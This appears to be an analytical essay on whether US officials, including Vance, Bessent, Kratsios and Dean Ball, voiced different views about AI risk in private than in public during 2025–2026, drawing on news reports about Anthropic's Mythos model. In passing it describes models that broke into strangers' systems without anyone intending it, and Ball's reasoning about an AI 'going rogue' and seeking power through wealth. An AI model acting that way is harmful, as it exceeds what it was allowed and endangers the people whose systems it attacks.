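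Kratsios told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that he opposed regulating harms that nobody had demonstrated. By September, companies had demonstrated that their models could break into strangers' systems without anyone intending it. He then took part in a meeting that set dates for voluntary safeguards. This could mean he was revising a low estimate of the risk, but it is equally consistent with his position in January, when he was already willing to fund research but not to regulate. Distinguishing these explanations would require Kratsios to back a safeguard in 2026 that he had rejected in 2025 because he thought the harm unproven, and the voluntary pledges don't meet that standard.

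## Did officials speak differently in private?

Some officials sounded more worried about AI in private than in public, if journalists' accounts from 2026 are right. But they worried mostly about cyberattacks, a danger officials had already acknowledged, and none of the accounts includes a serving official's numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The best first-hand source is Dean Ball, who was free to explain himself after leaving the White House.

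### Vance's call with AI executives

In April 2026, Vance held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Bessent, Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part. The Wall Street Journal described the call in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), citing people familiar with the matter.

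According to the Journal, Vance was alarmed. He feared that models like Mythos would lead to cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns, where local governments couldn't cope. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. His concern came partly from a White House briefing on what the new models could do.

CNBC had reported in April on what may have been the same call. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) summarizes CNBC's account, in which Vance and Bessent questioned executives about the security of their models a week before Mythos came out. The listed participants include the heads of two cybersecurity companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, but not Musk. So there may have been two calls, or the sources may have remembered one call differently. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI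 Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* tells much the same story as the Journal but credits other media reports, so it isn't an independent source.

The table sets the call beside what Vance said in public.

| When | Setting | What Vance said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Speech in Paris | "Hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future |
| May 2025 | Interview in Rome | People could soon wake up in a world with no cybersecurity |
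| Late 2025 | Newsmax interview | AI was "still in many cases very dumb" |
| April 2026 | Private call | AI-driven attacks could hit small-town banks, hospitals and water plants |
| Early September 2026 | Christian podcast | There was "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI |
| 14 September 2026 | Remarks to reporters | AI companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" |

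Vance's fear on the call was close to the one he had described publicly in Rome, so the Journal's report isn't evidence that he privately believed in different dangers. It does suggest that he had come to see the danger as nearer. In the Newsmax interview, quoted in The Daily Beast's *JD Vance Slams ChatGPT's 'Weird Porn' Venture*, he had played down what AI could do. Nobody has reported that he mentioned extinction, bioweapons or a runaway model on the call. That fits a narrowed view of the risk, but one wouldn't expect those subjects to come up in a call about hacking.

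By September he was again suspicious of the companies whose help he had asked for. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) quotes him saying there were "obviously risks to AI" but that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them". When a reporter asked about calls for a pause, he said that AI development was "something that we're concerned by", that the government should "regulate smartly", and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he also told Americans they "should not be scared".

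Vance's remarks in April and September are compatible. He could want AI companies to help protect a water plant and still think the rules they proposed were meant to hold back competitors. He had voiced the same suspicion in the Senate in 2024 and in Paris in 2025, so whatever he learned about Mythos doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

Vance also had a political reason to sound both worried and reassuring. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, a hostile opinion piece in Salon, treats Vance's half-sceptical stance as an act for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. Vance's remark about "dark energy" would suit that purpose too. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts the remark with the administration's push for deregulation. It resembles the worries about chatbots and loneliness that he expressed in Rome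 more than a fear of catastrophe.

### Bessent and the critics of Anthropic

The evidence that Bessent was worried is stronger. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that he and Powell held their urgent meeting with bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Hassett then confirmed the meeting and its purpose on Fox News. Named officials don't usually confirm leaks like this.

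Bessent kept pressing, and by late May he had privately expressed alarm at how slowly AI policy was moving, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. Axios reported that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. This is good evidence that he took the cyber risk seriously. But protecting banks is part of a treasury secretary's job, and he could do it diligently without expecting anything worse than a financial crisis.

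Some of the most informative private remarks came from officials who disliked Anthropic. The administration was trying to blacklist the company, so they had a reason to belittle its model. But they conceded that its tools could damage national security in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). As with Vance in Paris, though, the danger they accepted depended on who was using the AI.

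### A cabinet divided over regulation

In September 2026, The Atlantic reported that the cabinet had split over whether to rein in AI. According to Raw Story's summary, *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), Wiles and Bessent were seen as open to regulation, while Lutnick didn't want the federal government to interfere. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut ties with Anthropic because it wouldn't drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

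Raw Story describes a split over regulation, although its headline suggests that the officials disagreed about an existential threat. An official with either view of the danger could take either side on regulation, as the table shows.

| | Thinks the danger is serious | Thinks the danger is small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours regulation | Wants to prevent attacks | Wants to please voters or control the companies |
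| Opposes regulation | Thinks rules would fail or help China | Sees nothing to regulate |

In June, Lutnick let companies and agencies have Mythos after the government had blocked access, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Zimmermann (2026), *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). He presumably accepted that the model could do harm without them, unless the phrase was just official language. So his opposition to regulation three months later doesn't show that he thought AI was harmless.

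Hegseth's position is harder to determine. In the spring, two senior White House officials described three camps to Politico. In their account, as relayed by TechCentral.ie, Hegseth and Emil Michael, another Pentagon official, were among the "AI hawks" who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. One of the officials told Politico that the hawks were "afraid of it", as The Daily Beast also reports, but the fear was that China would get the technology. Hegseth could fear Chinese AI and still resent a company's limits on how his own department used AI.

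Wiles and Bessent were in the middle camp, which wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look at new models. Aides quoted in WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation* said that Wiles led the officials trying to revive the cancelled executive order and that Sacks opposed them. Wiles had spent her career running campaigns, so she may have been worried about voters as well as hacking.

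Sacks seems to have said much the same thing in public and in private. The Journal quotes him complaining on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He didn't think it was one, "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do", meaning using AI to strengthen their defences. His reported phone call to Trump in May was about licensing and China, which is consistent with his not being very frightened.

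The evidence about Trump's private views is indirect. On 14 September he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". Three days later, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. The meetings suggest that these officials thought the danger was real, although they may have been planning for hackers or for the midterms. If they had to sway Trump, he probably didn't privately share their view, at least about what to do.

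These factions also had ordinary bureaucratic reasons to disagree. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) describes tension between the Commerce Department and the White House technology office at a summit where officials were trying to look united. A month later, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the new Super Intelligence Force still had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

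### What Ball thought

Ball explained his views most fully in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and takes AI risk very seriously. He defined superintelligence as AI that is robustly better than humans at all cognitive work. He expected it in five to ten years or a little longer, and thought it 80–90% likely to arrive within 20. He didn't really believe in the threat of a model "going rogue" and turning on people, though he put the odds above zero.

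He gave two main reasons:

- Intelligence can't do everything on its own. An AI would need access to machines and weapons, and connecting it to them will take many years. He pointed out that some nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s.
- An AI that wanted power would do better by creating wealth than by using force. He argued that businesses have been the most successful conquerors of modern times, and that more intelligent beings tend to look for deals that benefit both sides.

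The second argument looks weak to me as a long-term guarantee. A business needs workers, customers and the protection of the law, but an AI that could do everything itself might need none of them. Ball described a possible future in which AI does most of the thinking and many people have little useful work. He also didn't expect anyone to fully solve alignment, and he admitted that if AI was creating a lot of wealth, it would be hard to tell whether anyone had solved it.

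Ball did take misuse seriously. He mocked the idea that it was enough to hold a terrorist legally liable for a pandemic ("I look forward to suing them") and thought AI companies had some responsibility to prevent such harms. He also worried about power concentrating in a few AI companies.

He still didn't favour much early regulation, because he thought that rules written before anyone understood the technology would lock in mistakes. His example was continual learning, an AI's ability to pick up new skills on the job. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a huge short-term memory, which wouldn't change the risks much, or by letting the model rewrite its own weights as it worked, which would change them a lot. He didn't want the government to bet on one of these in advance. He said he would bet his own money on a forecast he was 60 or 70% confident in, but that this wasn't enough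 confidence to impose a policy on millions of people.

Ball made exceptions for problems that were already well defined, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the Action Plan has measures on both. So he held a narrowed view of the risk and also doubted the remedies. He was closer to thinking AI was underhyped than overhyped, though his opposition to regulation alone might have suggested otherwise.

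Ball also changed his position when the evidence changed. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and he concluded that powerful abilities were coming sooner than he had thought. In 2025 he supported a successor bill, SB 53. But SB 53 required less of companies, so even in his case it's hard to say how much of the change came from a higher estimate of the danger and how much from the lighter requirements.

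He told 80,000 Hours that he had originally defended open models because he feared concentrated power. In public, he mostly argued that they were good for innovation, because he wanted to "say things that make sense to people". He believed both arguments, but the one he emphasized in public made him sound less worried. Other officials may have made the same choice.

### What Ball said about working in government

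Ball said on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*), that a staffer's job is "to execute the vision of the president". He said some staff persuade themselves that they know better than something the president has said, which "will not get you far", particularly in this administration.

Ball also said there was almost no time to think on the job, so newcomers needed to arrive with their policy ideas already worked out. Before he started, he wrote himself a letter warning that he might drift away from the "ground truth" and towards the logic of the system around him. If his colleagues also had little time to think, some may have spent 2025 acting on what they believed about AI in 2024.

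It seems unlikely that secret knowledge made officials less worried. Ball said that working at the White House had not taught him tremendously more about what went on inside the leading AI companies than his interviewer knew. The problem he remembered from government was getting the armed forces to use AI at all, and he worried more about slow adoption than about generals handing control to it. His account gives some idea of what people around him cared about, but he was describing their jobs and incentives, so it doesn't show how likely Kratsios or Sacks thought a catastrophe was.

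### Are private words more sincere?

Historical studies of leaders' private records give some reason to expect private and public beliefs to be similar. But the evidence of what US officials said privately about AI risk is much weaker than a tape recording, and its quality varies a lot.

| Evidence | Closeness of the source | Subject | Main reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball on his own views | The speaker, on the record | Danger and policy | He had left government and had a reputation to protect |
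| Bessent's warning to banks | Unnamed sources, with Hassett's confirmation | Danger | Warning banks is part of his job |
| Vance's call | Unnamed people familiar with it | Danger | He wanted the executives' help |
| Bessent's alarm at delays | Unnamed sources | Mostly policy | Officials were fighting over who was in charge |
| The cabinet split | A summary of The Atlantic's report | Policy | Says little about anyone's estimate of the risk |

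People who leak usually want something. The story about Bessent's alarm came out on 22 May, the morning after Trump called off the signing, when supporters of the order had good reason to show that a senior figure was worried. It also said Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. The Journal's sources included officials who resented Cairncross's control of the response to Mythos and others who thought the reaction was excessive. A story about an alarmed vice president could have helped the first group by making the danger look urgent, or the second by making the White House look panicky.

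A private audience is still an audience. Vance was asking executives to do something, and sounding alarmed is a good way to get people to act. Suppose an official who was really frightened would sound alarmed on such a call 90% of the time, and one who mainly wanted cooperation would do so 60% of the time. An observer who started at 50% should then raise the probability that Vance was really frightened only to 60%. (The percentages are invented.)

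Reported words may also be inexact. Even Vance's "Trojan horse" remark, which he made on camera, has been quoted in two ways. IANS quotes him as saying the companies were "talking to the government", while Rupar (2026), who posted a clip, has "coming to". That difference doesn't matter, but someone recalling a phone call weeks later could easily make a more important change, such as turning "could" into "will".

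Ball's interviews have their own biases. He had just left the administration after drafting its main AI document, so he had reasons to defend it and to stay on good terms with his former colleagues. By the time he talked to Ezra Klein in 2026 for The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, he was furious about how the government was treating Anthropic, so he may now be harsher about those colleagues. He also knew that 80,000 Hours' listeners worry about AI, so I put more weight on his telling them that rogue AI was unlikely than on his assuring them that he took the technology seriously.

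### Which records would be better, and when they might open

The best evidence would be a probability of catastrophe that an official wrote down before April 2026 and didn't expect outsiders to read. Few officials are likely to have left one. Records more likely to exist include the briefing that alarmed Vance, notes of the questions he asked, agencies' comments on the Action Plan, and successive drafts of executive orders. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes one such draft, for a self-regulatory body, citing two people who had seen it. A deleted sentence about loss of control, with a note explaining the deletion, would be better evidence than most of the leaks.

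Two laws largely determine when outsiders could see these papers. The Presidential Records Act covers the president's and vice president's offices, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers agencies.

| Record | Law | Earliest likely access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House memos and Vance's briefing papers | Presidential Records Act | Requests from January 2034, though a president can keep confidential advice closed until January 2041 |
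| Emails and comments at Commerce, the Treasury and OSTP | FOIA | Requests now, though agencies can withhold internal deliberations for 25 years |
| Classified assessments of AI models | Declassification rules | Often 25 years or more |

The White House dates assume that Trump's term ends in January 2029, that the law doesn't change and that officials kept the records. OSTP, which drafted the Action Plan, is an exception within the White House. Congress created it by statute and FOIA applies to it, so researchers can already request its papers. They would probably get heavily redacted copies, and records of the full argument over a 2025 draft could stay closed until 2050.

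Some of the evidence may never reach an archive. Ball usually had 30 or 40 unread messages, some of them on Signal and WhatsApp. White House staff who do official business on a private account have to copy the messages to an official one within 20 days, but it's hard to check whether they do, and Signal can delete messages automatically.

The way the government now handles AI could widen the gaps. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process the government was developing with AI companies in August kept many details confidential. Companies can also ask agencies to protect commercial secrets from release. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.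 Instructions given by phone leave no record to request, and if that office falls under the Presidential Records Act, its notes would stay closed until at least 2034.

Former officials may talk sooner. Wiles coordinated the White House's AI work for about eight months before leaving her post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. She probably heard more of these arguments than anyone, but her account would have the same weaknesses as Ball's unless she kept notes.
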